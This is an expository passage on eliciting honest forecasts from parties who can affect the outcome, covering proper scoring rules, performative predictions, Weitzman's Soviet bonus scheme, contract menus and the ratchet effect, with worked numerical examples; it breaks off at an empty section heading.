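# Getting honest forecasts from parties who can influence the outcome

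## Why rewards for accuracy fail when the forecaster can change the outcome

Forecast elicitation is the study of how to get people to state what they really expect to happen. It first developed for outside experts such as weather forecasters, who can be paid by a formula under which they expect to earn the most by saying what they believe. These formulas usually assume that the forecaster can't change the outcome. However, organisations often need forecasts from insiders, who can change the outcome and also know more about it than anyone else. For example, a planner asks a factory how much it will produce next year, a company asks its sales staff what they will sell, and a regulator asks an AI developer when its models will become capable of something dangerous.

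Suppose that in January a company director, who has to book advertising and warehouse space, asks a project lead for the probability that a new product will ship by June. The director is the *principal*, the party that wants the forecast. The project lead is the *reporter*, the party that gives the forecast and can also affect the outcome. The director asks the lead because the lead has what economists call *private information*, such as which components keep failing their tests and which engineer is about to resign. The lead also makes choices that the director cannot observe, such as how hard to push the team. Economists call this *hidden action*, or moral hazard.

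Motivating effort and getting an honest forecast are each manageable alone. A bonus for shipping on time could motivate the lead if the director knew how effort translates into a release date, and a reward for accuracy could produce an honest forecast if the lead had no control over the date. *Predicting Your Own Effort* (Bacon, Chen and colleagues, 2012) studies the two problems together, in a model where a worker and a manager predict when a software task will be finished. The worker cannot finish sooner than their best effort allows, but can work slowly or pretend that a finished task is still under way. The company needs the worker's information to set the reward, but once the reward depends on that information, the worker has a reason to distort the information, the work, or both.

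### How a scoring rule makes honesty pay

The best-known reward for accuracy comes from meteorology. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau worried that forecasters were studying the scoring system instead of the weather. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he wrote of "hedging" and "playing the system", and wanted a score that would not influence the forecaster in any undesirable way. He proposed a penalty, calculated by squaring the gap between the stated probability of each possible outcome and what happened (1 if it occurred, 0 if not), adding up the squares for each forecast, and averaging over all the forecasts. Perfect forecasting scores 0 and the worst possible scores 2. In his example of ten rain forecasts, the forecaster scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and someone with no skill who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

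For a yes-or-no event it is handier to turn the penalty into a payment. Let x be 1 if the product ships by June and 0 if it does not, and let p be the probability that the project lead reports. The company pays 1 − (x − p)². If the lead privately believes that the chance is q, the expected payment works out as

1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)².

The middle term reflects how uncertain the release is and does not depend on the lead's report. The last term is the squared distance between the report and the belief, which is zero only when the two are equal. A lead who believes the chance is 60% therefore expects 0.76 from reporting 60% and 0.67 from reporting 90%.

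Many reasonable-looking formulas lack this property. If the company paid 1 minus the gap between x and p, without squaring it, the same lead would expect 0.52 from honestly reporting 60% and 0.60 from claiming certainty. Statisticians call a formula that has this property a *proper scoring rule*. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) sets out the standard definition, in which a rule is proper if forecasters get their highest expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe, and strictly proper if no other report does equally well.

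Even for an outsider, the guarantee covers only reporters who care solely about their average payment. An honest report of 60% pays 0.84 if the product ships and 0.64 if it does not. A report of 50% pays 0.75 either way, and a cautious person might well prefer that certainty. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) explains that a rule that is proper for a reporter indifferent to risk need not be proper for one who dislikes it. A proper rule also may not pay enough to make a reporter do costly research before answering.

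Economists and statisticians can often repair those defects by adjusting the formula. But the formula also rests on a deeper assumption, that "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event". Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, trace this explicit statement of it to a 1956 paper by McCarthy. Brier did not need to state the assumption because his forecasters predicted the weather, which they could not influence.

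### What changes when the reporter can act

The project lead can do the equivalent. By working normally and reporting an honest 60%, the lead can expect a score of 0.76. Now suppose the lead can make sure that the product misses June, perhaps by leaving a known bug alone until July. Blocking the release and reporting 0% guarantees the maximum score of 1. The report is still honest, because the lead intends to block the release. The formula still rewards honest forecasting, but sabotage raises the lead's expected score by 0.24.

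Guaranteeing a June release and reporting 100% would earn the same payment of 1, so the choice depends on which is easier, and delaying a product is usually much easier than guaranteeing its release on time. The lead can also gain by slackening just enough to lower the chance of a June release to 30% and reporting 30%, which raises the expected payment to 0.79.

Under the quadratic rule, an honest reporter expects a score of 1 − q(1 − q), which is lowest at even odds and rises towards certainty in either direction. Under every strictly proper rule, the expected payment for honesty is a strictly convex function of the belief, so it is highest at one extreme or the other. A reporter who could set the odds without effort or expense, and cared only about the score, would therefore always push them to an extreme. The designer can choose which extreme pays more. This makes possible the *principal-aligned*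 rules that Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) characterised, which never reward the reporter for making the outcome worse for the principal.

Whether a lead would really delay a product for 0.24 depends on what else they stand to gain or lose. Bacon and colleagues assume that pay and promotion already favour good work, and ask only that the scoring not undermine those incentives. That is a sensible minimum, but it leaves open how strong the other incentives are in each workplace.

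The same problem arises when a company replaces the single reporter with a betting market among its staff, as Hewlett-Packard, Yahoo! and Google did. In *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007) modelled employees who bet on whether a project will meet its deadline and then go back to work on it. Employees who bet on success gain by helping the project, and those who bet on failure gain by hindering it. Some of this effort is wasted because the two sides partly offset each other, but in general they do not cancel out. In the two-person version, the helper pushes harder when the market odds imply that success is less likely than not, and the hinderer pushes harder when they imply that it is more likely. So the market alters the project's chances while informing the executive about it. Ottaviani and Sørensen left measuring the size of this effect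 in practice to later work.

Changing an outcome can take very little effort. In October 2025 Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended an earnings call by reading out "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3". Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025) reported that these words were part of an $84,000 betting market on what people would say during the call. Armstrong called it spontaneous fun. DL News found it unclear whether he or any colleague had placed a bet, and a spokesperson said that company controls forbid employees to do so. The episode shows that Armstrong was able to affect the bets, but not why he did it. In September 2026, staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees such markets in the United States, told exchanges that they regard bets on what a person will say or do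 as presumptively open to manipulation, according to Tupikova (2026), in *CFTC Staff Say Mention Markets Are Presumptively Open to Manipulation*.

### Influence through the forecast and through the decision

A reporter can influence the outcome by acting on it, but also merely by stating a forecast. If the project lead's 60% forecast reaches the retailers, some may give the shelf space to a competitor, and the company may then see little point in hurrying. Researchers call a forecast *performative* if it changes the outcome because people believe it or act on it. Such a forecast can make the predicted outcome more likely or less likely. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper whose readers withdraw their money because it predicted a bank run. Boeken and colleagues give the opposite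 case, in which a forecast of rising Covid-19 infections leads policymakers to impose social distancing, and the predicted rise does not happen.

Honesty is harder to define when the forecaster can change the outcome, because the forecaster's belief depends on what it is about to announce. Oesterheld and colleagues call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes once the forecast is out. In their bank example, forecasts of a 10%, 60% and 90% chance of a run all meet that standard. Under the quadratic payment, the 10% and 90% forecasts each earn an expected 0.91, while the 60% forecast earns 0.76. A newspaper that wanted only a good score would therefore have no reason to prefer a 10% chance of a run to a 90% chance.

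In the remaining case, the forecaster influences the principal's decision rather than the predicted event. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, describes a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park unless the forecaster puts the chance of rain above some threshold, in which case the mayor will hire a banquet hall owned by the forecaster's relative. If the threshold is 50% and the forecaster believes the chance of rain is 40%, an honest report has an expected payment of 0.76 under the quadratic rule, while a report of 51% has one of about 0.75. Lying costs the forecaster roughly 0.012, so any kickback worth more than that makes it profitable. The quadratic rule reduces the expected payment very little for small lies, and a small lie is enough to change the decision when the forecaster's true belief is near the threshold.

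Boutilier shows that if the mayor knew exactly what the hall was worth to the forecaster, a payment could offset it and restore honesty, but principals rarely know that much. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (Wüthrich, York and Parkes, 2023) proves that no finite budget can rule out manipulation when experts have stakes of their own and the decision responds to what they believe. The worst-case distortion grows with those stakes relative to the budget.

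A reporter with no outside interest in the outcome may still acquire a stake in it. When the principal will use the forecast to choose between two plans, a reporter paid for accuracy does best if the principal picks the plan with the more predictable result. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson) shows that this gives the reporter a reason to steer the choice.

### Honest, accurate and promised

From here on, an *honest forecast* is one that states what the reporter believes will happen, given what the reporter intends to do. An accurate forecast is one that turns out right. Over a long run of forecasts, a weather forecaster's honesty and accuracy go together, so a good record is evidence of honesty. But a reporter who can influence the outcome can make a forecast come true, so the forecast can be accurate without having been honest.

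Bacon and colleagues illustrate this failure with two scores, one for a manager who predicts how long a task will take and one for the worker who does it. The manager loses points for any gap between the predicted and actual completion times. The worker's score is twice the predicted time minus the actual time. Suppose a task needs ten weeks. If the manager predicts ten and the worker takes ten, the manager loses nothing and the worker scores 10. If they agree to predict fourteen and the worker deliberately takes fourteen, the forecast is still perfect, so the manager loses nothing and the worker scores 14, but the company loses four weeks.

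If the pair planned the delay from the start, their forecast was strictly speaking honest, because they said fourteen weeks and meant it. If they expected to finish in ten, said fourteen to be safe and slowed down later, it was dishonest even though it came true. The company sees the same record in both cases. It wanted to know how soon the task could be done, and a forecast of when the pair will finish does not answer that. Bacon and colleagues therefore ask for the expected time under best effort, and require the scores to reward best effort too.

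In organisations, one number often serves as a forecast, a target and a promise. A *target* is a level of performance against which the principal later judges the reporter, and a promise is a commitment that others rely on when they make their own plans. The economist Martin Weitzman's *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976) explains why planners could not simply drop targets and pay for output. Factories depend on one another's deliveries, so planners need to know in advance roughly what each will produce, and unexpected extra output is of little use. When there is a penalty for falling short of the announced figure, Weitzman's enterprise makes an extra effort to reach it whenever the effort costs less than the penalty. Planners can then depend on the figure more, but they learn less from it about what the enterprise could have done.

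### Which way the lie runs

How a forecast will be used determines whether a reporter shades it up or down. If it will become a target, the reporter wants it low. Weitzman describes managers who try to convince their superiors that output is likely to be small so that they get an easier quota. (They may also hold back output to keep the next quota low, which economists call the ratchet effect.) The difference between what a reporter could achieve and the easier target it argues for is called *slack*. The same motive applies to costs, but there the reporter wants a high number. A contractor who must bear part of any overrun, for example, has reason to start from a high estimate.

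When a high forecast would attract money or attention, the forecaster wants to report one. In Boutilier's example, a company division misreports demand for certain products to draw research spending to itself. Sometimes two experts misreport the same quantity in opposite directions. In an example from Wüthrich and colleagues, a city asks about the risk of a hurricane before deciding how much to spend on flood barriers. An expert with ties to a construction firm overstates the risk, and one who owns property that the barriers would devalue understates it.

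The same reporter can do both at different times. A project lead who promised June when the board was choosing which products to fund may raise serious technical doubts once a bonus is about to depend on meeting that date. A principal therefore cannot correct forecasts with a standard discount, even for someone whose habits it knows well. It has to consider how the reporter expected the forecast to be used. A reporter who expects a discount can also pad the figure in advance.

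Several kinds of evidence bear on how far real reporters behave like this. Mathematical results show what a given payment formula encourages, under stated assumptions about what reporters know and want. In laboratory experiments, the researcher gives participants their private information and so can see exactly who misreports and by how much, but the stakes are small. Records from Soviet enterprises, sales forces, company budgets and regulated industries involve real stakes, but the researcher sees only the forecast and the result and has to infer what the forecaster believed. For AI developers, the evidence consists of published predictions and some disclosures to regulators, and covers only a few years.

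## Theory: bonus schemes that pay for both the forecast and the result

Under the older Soviet bonus system, planners set an enterprise's target and the bonus for meeting it, then added to the bonus for output above the target and deducted from it for a shortfall. This gave managers a reason to seek a low target. A reform that began in 1971 tried to remove that motive by letting each enterprise choose its own target and offering a larger bonus for a higher one. Weitzman turned the official instructions into a short mathematical model, which other economists then criticised and extended.

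### How the scheme pays

The planners begin by giving the enterprise a tentative target, a bonus fund for meeting it, and three rates, α, β and γ. The enterprise then picks its own target, and the fund rises or falls by β for each unit by which that target differs from the tentative one. At the end of the period, the enterprise receives the revised fund plus α for every unit of output above its own target, or minus γ for every unit below it. If B is the original fund, T the tentative target, F the target that the enterprise chooses and y its output, the bonus is

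B + β(F − T) + α(y − F) if output reaches the chosen target, and

B + β(F − T) − γ(F − y) if it falls short.

The rates must satisfy 0 < α < β < γ. The enterprise then earns more for a unit it promises and delivers than for one it delivers without promising, and it loses more for failing to deliver a promised unit than it gained by promising it. The Soviet standards required γ to be at least 30% above β, and α to be at least 30% below β.

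Suppose the tentative target is 80 units, the fund is 1,000 roubles and the rates are 7, 10 and 13, which just satisfy the 30% rule. The enterprise knows it will produce 100 units.

| Target chosen | Fund for that target | Adjustment for producing 100 | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1,000 | +140 | 1,140 |
| 100 | 1,200 | 0 | 1,200 |
| 120 | 1,400 | −260 | 1,140 |

The enterprise loses 3 roubles for every unit by which it overstates or understates its output. If the planners had set the target themselves and kept the fund at 1,000, the enterprise would have earned 1,140 by persuading them to lower the target to 80, but only 1,000 by admitting that it could produce 100.

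### A percentile, not an average

Enterprises rarely know their output this precisely. When output is uncertain, the enterprise has to weigh what it gains and loses by raising its target by one more unit. If output turns out high enough to cover that unit, the enterprise earns β on it instead of α, a gain of β − α. If output is too low, the enterprise adds β to its fund but then pays γ for the shortfall, a loss of γ − β. An enterprise that wants the highest average bonus should raise its target until the two balance. With P for the probability that output reaches the target, that happens when

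P(β − α) = (1 − P)(γ − β), or P = (γ − β)/(γ − α).

At rates of 7, 10 and 13, P is one half, so the enterprise announces its median output, the level it is as likely to exceed as to miss. Planners can get a more cautious figure by raising γ, the penalty rate for shortfalls. If they raise it to 22, the enterprise announces a target it expects to meet 80% of the time. If they instead cut α to 1, it announces a target it expects to meet only 25% of the time.

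Hildebrandt (1976), in *The U.S. Versus the Soviet Incentive Models*, pointed out that a shopkeeper deciding how much stock to order faces the same problem. The shopkeeper loses money on each unsold item, which corresponds to γ − β here, and on each missed sale, which corresponds to β − α. The best order depends on the ratio of these two losses and usually differs from average demand.

The difference matters when the risks are lopsided. Suppose that a factory has a 70% chance of producing 100 units and a 30% chance of producing 60 because its furnace fails. Its average output is 88. At rates of 7, 10 and 13, it does best by announcing 100, which gives it an expected bonus of 1,044 roubles. If the planners raise γ from 13 to 22, it does best by announcing 60, although its beliefs have not changed. It does not announce 88 in either case. A planner who knows the rates can work out which percentile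 the factory is reporting, but one who adds up targets as if they were averages will misjudge total output. At the original rates, ten such factories would promise 1,000 units and deliver 880 on average.

As with scoring rules, risk aversion distorts the report. Weitzman shows that cautious managers choose lower targets, so the formula gives only a minimum for P. At the original rates, announcing 100 pays the furnace factory either 1,200 or 680 roubles, while announcing 60 pays either 1,080 or 800. A cautious manager might well give up 48 roubles of expected bonus for the narrower range. Planners who don't know how risk-averse the manager is can't tell whether a low target reflects poor prospects or caution.

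### Meeting the target through effort

When extra effort costs less than the penalty, Weitzman's enterprise works harder to make up any shortfall, and the cost of that effort per unit replaces γ in the formula. If this cost is 11 roubles, P is (11 − 10)/(11 − 7), or one quarter. The enterprise therefore announces a target that normal effort would reach only a quarter of the time, and works hard enough to reach it every time. A planner who saw no shortfalls in the record might conclude that the targets were easy, when they were demanding.

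In a more realistic version, each further unit takes more effort than the last. *Motivational and Information Aspects of the Reward Systems* (Wang, 1993) describes a model of this kind that Miller and Thornton published in 1978. The enterprise announces its target, learns how much normal effort would produce, and only then decides how hard to work. Suppose normal effort would produce anything from 80 to 100 units with equal likelihood, depending on luck, and that the first extra unit takes effort worth 1 rouble, the second 2 roubles, and so on. At rates of 7, 10 and 13, the enterprise's best target is about 100. If normal effort would produce 96, it works for 7 more units and delivers 103. If normal effort would produce only 85, it works for 13 more and still falls short, at 98. If normal effort would produce between 87 and 93, it works just hard enough to deliver 100. About 30% of its forecasts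 therefore come out exactly right, through adjusted effort rather than foresight.

Rees's 1985 analysis, which Wang also discusses, shows that putting the three rates in the right order is not enough to make the enterprise reveal what it could produce. The planners also have to match β to the manager's own trade-off between income and effort, which they usually can't observe. Otherwise they learn only how much the enterprise is willing to produce at the rate offered, and there may still be slack.

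β also affects spending. Hildebrandt extended the model to an enterprise that decides how much to spend on production and bears a share of the cost. If the effect of luck on output doesn't depend on spending, β alone determines how much the enterprise spends, while α and γ affect only how cautious its target is. For example, with β at 10 and the enterprise bearing half of its costs, it would spend up to 20 roubles to produce one more unit.

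### Setting the rates

Weitzman advised planners to base the rates on what output is worth to the rest of the economy. β should reflect the value of an extra unit promised in advance, α the value of an extra unit that arrives unexpectedly, and γ the loss from each unit of shortfall. If an unexpected tonne of steel would sit in a yard while a missing tonne would stop an assembly line, α should be low and γ high. He expected γ to be highest for raw materials and basic intermediate goods, because shortages of these spread through later stages of production.

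If the enterprise can't affect its output, only the proportions between the rates matter. If it can, the rates should equal the full social values, or the enterprise will not work as hard as it should. Rates set this way also make it in the enterprise's interest to choose the target that the planners would have picked with the same information. Weitzman found no evidence in 1976 that Soviet planners had seriously analysed how to set the rates. With rates at the 30% minimum, every enterprise would do best to report its median, however much damage a shortage of its product would do.

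### Menus of contracts

Each target a Soviet enterprise could choose came with its own payment terms, so the enterprise was in effect choosing from a menu of contracts, and planners could infer from its choice what it expected. Economists have also studied menus of linear contracts, each of which pays a fixed sum plus a constant rate per unit.

Osband and Reichelstein (1985) took up the design of such payments in *Information-eliciting compensation schemes*. One general way to build them starts with a curve G that bends upwards. A reporter who forecasts F and then achieves y receives

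G(F) + G′(F)(y − F),

where G′(F) is the slope of the curve at F. This is the straight line that touches the curve at the forecast. Since a curve that bends upwards lies above all of these lines except where they touch it, a reporter with a given expectation gets the highest average payment by choosing the line that touches the curve at that expectation.

For example, let G(F) be 700 + F²/20. An enterprise that forecasts 80 receives 1,020 roubles, plus or minus 8 for each unit by which it beats or misses the forecast. A forecast of 100 brings 1,200 roubles and a rate of 10, and a forecast of 120 brings 1,420 roubles and a rate of 12. An enterprise that expects to produce 100 earns 1,200 on average if it forecasts 100, and 1,180 if it forecasts 80 or 120. The furnace factory would now announce 88, its true average. As with Brier's rule, the loss from misreporting grows with the square of the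 error. To get the average, however, the planners must give up penalising a shortfall at a higher rate than they reward a surplus.

Chen (2005), in *Salesforce Incentives, Market Information, and Production/Inventory Planning*, describes this quadratic version as a way to vary incentives with sales prospects. A salesperson who forecasts high sales accepts a higher commission rate and so has more reason to work. In Chen's model, the salesperson works equally hard in good and bad markets under a scheme with Weitzman's three fixed rates, such as the one Gonik introduced for IBM's sales staff in Brazil.

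Getting honest choices from a menu costs the principal something. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983) explain why in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, where a planner doesn't know whether an enterprise is strong or weak. In a simplified version, the planner values output at 10 roubles a unit and wants to maximize the value of output minus what it pays. A weak enterprise can produce y units at a cost of y²/10 and a strong one at half that cost, and two enterprises in three are weak. If the planner could tell them apart, it would order 50 units from a weak enterprise and 100 from a strong one, and pay each its costs. If it offered the same terms without being able to tell them apart, a strong enterprise could pose as weak and collect 250 roubles for 50 units that cost it only 125.

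To prevent this, the planner has to let the strong enterprise keep as much profit as it could make by posing as a weak one. The planner can reduce that amount by ordering less from weak enterprises. Its best menu offers 160 roubles for 40 units or 580 roubles for 100. A strong enterprise takes the larger order, produces the efficient amount and keeps 80 roubles of profit. A weak one makes no profit and produces 10 units less than the efficient amount.

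The same reasoning applies to regulated companies. In *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms* (1986), Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole considered a regulator who can see a company's costs but can't tell how much of them is due to poor effort. The regulator offers contracts that divide costs in different proportions. A company that expects low costs picks a contract that lets it keep most of any saving, while a company that expects high costs picks one that reimburses more of its costs. Britain's energy regulator later offered network companies a menu of options based on similar ideas.

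A menu's advantage over the simpler Soviet design depends on the setting. Chen compared the two in 81 numerical examples of a firm whose salesperson knows whether the market is good or poor. Profit under the three-rate scheme was on average 4.27% lower than under the best menu of two straight-line contracts. In all 81 examples, however, Chen's formula sets the commission in a poor market at zero, so the salesperson there receives a flat salary and makes no selling effort. The firm accepts that loss so that it can pay less to a salesperson in a good market. It also has to know in advance the possible market conditions and how likely each one is. Chen notes that the three-rate scheme is easier to run across many sales territories, since each new territory needs only a quota, while a menu needs a separate contract for every market condition.

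Freixas and colleagues question whether self-chosen targets are needed. If an enterprise knows what it will produce and the planner has no use for early notice, the planner can simply pay by results. The paper reports that with two possible types of enterprise, but not with more, the best version of the old Soviet scheme does as well as the best version of the new one. An announced target is useful in itself when the planner can act on it, for instance by arranging another source of supply.

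### Bargaining over the starting point

The reform also gave the enterprise a reason to bargain over the tentative target and the original fund. These do not affect which target the enterprise should choose, but they do affect how much it earns. If managers persuade the planners to start from 70 units instead of 80 for the same 1,000 roubles, they gain 100 roubles whatever target they then announce. Weitzman avoids the problem by having planners set the starting point from their own knowledge. In practice, the obvious source of that knowledge is last year's output, and relying on it gives managers a reason to hold output down.

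Holmstrom (1982) examined this problem in *Design of incentive schemes and the new Soviet Incentive model*. In Wang's account of the solution, the planners promise in advance to change the fund by β times any change in the tentative target. If they raise the tentative target from 80 to 100 after a good year, the fund rises from 1,000 to 1,200 roubles. An enterprise that announces and produces 100 then receives 1,200 roubles, the same as it would have received without the increase. If the planners had raised the target but left the fund at 1,000, the enterprise would have received 200 roubles less because of its good year.

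Holmstrom also found that letting the enterprise revise its target generally works better than fixing the target. In the simplest case, where output depends only on effort, an enterprise that exceeds a fixed target of 80 keeps working until one more unit costs it 7 roubles of effort. If it can raise its own target, it keeps working until one more unit costs 10. The enterprise gains, since it could have kept the target at 80, and so does the economy as long as the extra units are worth more than the effort. But Freixas and colleagues stress that Holmstrom's result depends on planners committing to a revision rule beforehand, which they think planners rarely do.

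### What the formulas take for granted

Weitzman's main results cover a single period. He assumes that the enterprise ignores the effect of this year's output on later targets, and that the planners keep to their announced rates. The Soviet rules came closer to these assumptions than annual planning did, because they set the figures for each year at the start of a five-year plan. The salesperson in Chen's model and companies choosing from a regulator's menu also rely on the firm or regulator to honour the contract after their choice has revealed what they know.

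All of these schemes also need a result that the principal can verify. The enterprise in Weitzman's model has a single measure of performance and a fixed mix of products. If its managers could meet a target measured in roubles by switching to more expensive goods, they could earn the bonus without supplying what customers needed.

The principal must also know whether it wants more or less of the thing it is asking about, because otherwise it has no basis for choosing the rates. The rates reward higher output, but they work equally well for costs if the principal reverses the sign. Weitzman suggests using them when a government hires a firm to build a pilot nuclear reactor mainly to find out what one would cost. The firm would have reason to give its best estimate at the outset and still keep costs down.

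Finally, the forecast must not bring the reporter any other benefit. According to Wang, Loeb and Magat showed in 1978 that an enterprise may exaggerate if planners use forecasts to allocate capital, and Conn reached a similar conclusion the following year. Suppose the enterprise in the first example could win new machinery by forecasting 120 units instead of 100, and the machinery would raise its output to 115. Its bonus would be 1,335 roubles, after a 65-rouble penalty for missing its target by 5 units. If it forecast 100 and kept its old machines, it would earn only 1,200.

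## Theory: the ratchet effect, when good results raise the next target

A payment scheme that rewards honest forecasts in one year can fail when the same parties use it every year. Suppose an enterprise could produce 100 units but decides to produce 82 because a better result would raise its next target. This behavior is called the ratchet effect. Under the three-rate Soviet scheme, the enterprise does best to announce 82. That forecast is honest, but the planner doesn't learn that the enterprise could have produced 100.

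Weitzman thought in 1976 that the reform's five-year targets made this problem much less severe but did not remove it. He modelled the problem in 1980.

### What is left of the bonus

In *The 'Ratchet Principle' and Performance Incentives* (1980), Weitzman has the planner follow a fixed rule. The enterprise earns a bonus for each unit of output above its target, and the next target rises by a share λ of any excess. If y is this year's output and T this year's target, next year's target is

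T + λ(y − T).

Suppose the enterprise produces one extra unit this year and leaves its later output unchanged. Next year's target is then higher by λ. The rule carries over a share 1 − λ of each target into the next, so the increase shrinks to λ(1 − λ) the year after, then to λ(1 − λ)², and so on. Each increase costs the enterprise that fraction of a unit's bonus. If the enterprise discounts future money at a rate r, the total cost is

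λ/(1 + r) + λ(1 − λ)/(1 + r)² + λ(1 − λ)²/(1 + r)³ + … = λ/(r + λ).

The share of the bonus that remains is 1 − λ/(r + λ), or r/(r + λ). With λ at 0.5 and r at 0.1, that is one sixth. A bonus of 10 roubles for an extra unit is then worth 1.67 roubles, because higher targets later reduce its value by 8.33.

Without discounting, the increases in later targets add up to one unit. The bonus therefore resembles an interest-free loan. The enterprise eventually pays all of it back, sooner if λ is higher, and gains only from having had the money early.

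The ratchet can greatly reduce effort. Suppose the first extra unit takes effort worth 1 rouble, the second 2 roubles, and so on. A one-off bonus of 10 roubles a unit would make it worth producing 10 extra units, but with the ratchet only the first is worth the effort. According to Keren, Miller and Thornton in *The Ratchet*, the ratchet typically, but not always, keeps output below full capacity under the older Soviet bonus rules.

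The loss also depends on how long the extra unit stays in the target. Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete (2025), in *Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field*, use a simpler version in which past sales affect only the next target. At the same λ and r, about 55% of the bonus is left. They estimate that salespeople at a Chilean drinks company sold 19% more when ratcheting fell by one standard deviation, so the loss is still big enough to matter in practice.

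In Weitzman's model, the planner could restore the incentive by paying 60 roubles a unit instead of 10. But a breakdown that reduced output by 10 units would then cut that year's bonus by 600 roubles instead of 100, which a cautious manager would dislike. *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* (Bhaskar, 2013) describes a further difficulty when neither side knows at first how hard the job is. A worker can always improve their prospects by shirking now, so the principal has to offer stronger incentives to prevent it. But stronger incentives in any period make shirking in earlier periods more tempting, so the problem gets harder as the relationship gets longer.

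### A planner who acts on what it learns

In Weitzman's model, the planner follows a rule that the enterprise can predict. Freixas and colleagues studied a planner who makes no promises and chooses the best terms each year, using what earlier output has revealed.

In the earlier example of strong and weak enterprises, the best menu for a single year offered 160 roubles for 40 units or 580 roubles for 100. Strong enterprises took the larger order and kept 80 roubles of profit.

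Now suppose there are two years and no discounting. A strong enterprise that takes the larger order in the first year reveals that it is strong. In the second year the planner offers it 500 roubles for 100 units, which only covers its costs, so it earns 80 roubles over the two years. If it takes the smaller order instead, it also earns 80 roubles in the first year, because the 40 units cost it only 80 to produce. When every strong enterprise does this, the planner can't tell which ones are strong and has to offer the same menu again. Each strong enterprise then earns another 80 roubles, for a total of 160. So in the first year they all imitate weak ones, which economists call *pooling*.

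The planner can buy honesty by paying more for the larger order in the first year.

| First-year payment for 100 units | What strong enterprises do |
|---|---|
| Less than 660 roubles | All take the smaller order |
| Between 660 and 705 roubles | Some take the smaller order |
| More than 705 roubles | All take the larger order |

In the middle range, the outcome is unstable if all strong enterprises imitate weak ones or if none do. If none did, the planner would assume that any enterprise that had taken the smaller order was weak, and would offer it 250 roubles for 50 units the next year. A strong enterprise could make 125 roubles from that offer, so it would gain by imitating a weak one. If all strong enterprises did this, the planner would offer less generous terms, and they would no longer gain from it.

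The planner does better here by paying for honesty. After paying the enterprises, it gains about 592 roubles per enterprise over the two years if it pays 705 for the larger order, and 540 if it offers the original menu and gets pooling. It would gain 600 if it could promise to keep the original menu for both years. Freixas and colleagues find that paying for honesty makes less sense when enterprises are very alike and the future matters a lot, because the information is then expensive and not very useful. They also find that a planner may do best by setting first-year terms that weak enterprises can't accept, so that a strong enterprise that wants to look weak would have to produce nothing.

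A large enough payment for honesty will attract weak enterprises too. If the first-year choice determines the terms for the next five years instead of one, a strong enterprise gives up 625 roubles by revealing that it is strong, so the planner has to offer 1,205 roubles for the larger order. A weak enterprise could fill that order at a cost of 1,000 roubles, keep 205 and refuse all later orders. To deter it, the planner would have to raise the order to about 119 units, and the last of those units would cost even a strong enterprise more to produce than they are worth.

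### Why full honesty becomes impossible

In *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (1988), Laffont and Tirole replace the two types with a continuous range of firms, from most to least efficient. As in their 1986 model, the regulator sees a firm's costs but not its effort, but the regulator now pays for a project in each of two periods. They prove that no first-period payment scheme can get every firm to reveal how efficient it is.

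A firm that imitates a slightly less efficient neighbour loses very little in the first period, because a small step away from its best choice hardly matters. This loss grows with the square of the gap in efficiency between the two firms, while the firm's gain in the second period grows in proportion to the gap, so the gain is bigger if the neighbour is close enough. The regulator could pay the firm extra not to imitate its neighbour, but then the neighbour would imitate the firm, take the extra payment and leave before the second period.

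At best, the regulator may be able to sort firms into bands, where all firms in a band choose the same cost. If effort e costs a firm αe²/2 and the firm puts weight δ on the second period, the costs chosen in different bands must be at least δ/α apart. The regulator therefore gets coarser information from firms that care more about the future.

When the firms differ only slightly, the regulator does best either by having almost all of them choose the same cost level or by using a complicated pattern in which even firms far apart within that small range choose the same cost. Laffont and Tirole could not show which is better. With a single cost target, the most efficient firms can put in little effort, while the least efficient work harder than they would if the regulator had full information. In one version of the model, average effort in the first period is the same as if the regulator could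 commit to its terms. Having different firms choose the same cost can therefore hide a great deal of information from the regulator without lowering average performance.

### Long commitments

According to Laffont and Tirole, a regulator that could commit in advance would offer the same contract in both periods and ignore what it learned in the first. In the two-type example, strong enterprises would then take the larger order from the start. But by the second year the planner would know which enterprises would accept 500 roubles instead of 580, and would be tempted to break its promise.

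Raising an enterprise's order could do damage even if both sides welcomed the change, because enterprises might expect it. Once the planner knows which enterprises are weak, it can raise their orders from 40 units to 50 and gain 10 roubles from each without leaving them worse off. But strong enterprises that expected this would pose as weak in the first year, since the larger order would bring them 125 roubles of profit instead of 80.

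Freixas and colleagues give more practical reasons why planners rarely commit. A new planner may not honour a predecessor's promises, detailed long-term agreements with many enterprises are expensive to write, and planners may later learn things they want to use. Bojilov and colleagues also consider it unrealistic for a company to promise never to use past results.

Planners can more easily promise to delay raising targets. If extra output first affected targets after five years instead of one, an enterprise in Weitzman's model would keep about 43% of its bonus. But a five-year plan does not give this protection every year. If planners looked only at output in the plan's last year, and raised all five of the next plan's annual targets by half of any excess, an extra unit that year would earn the enterprise 10 roubles and later cost it nearly 19. The enterprise would then hold the unit back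 even if it took no effort to produce.

A planner can raise a target after a good year without punishing success. If new machinery permanently adds 20 units to output and the target rises by 10, the new target is easier to meet. Matějka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2024) show in *The Ratchet Effect* that earlier tests could find a ratchet effect where there was none. In their surveys of managers, targets rose after good performance but seemed easier to meet, especially where long-term commitments were more credible.

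### Peers, transfers and competition

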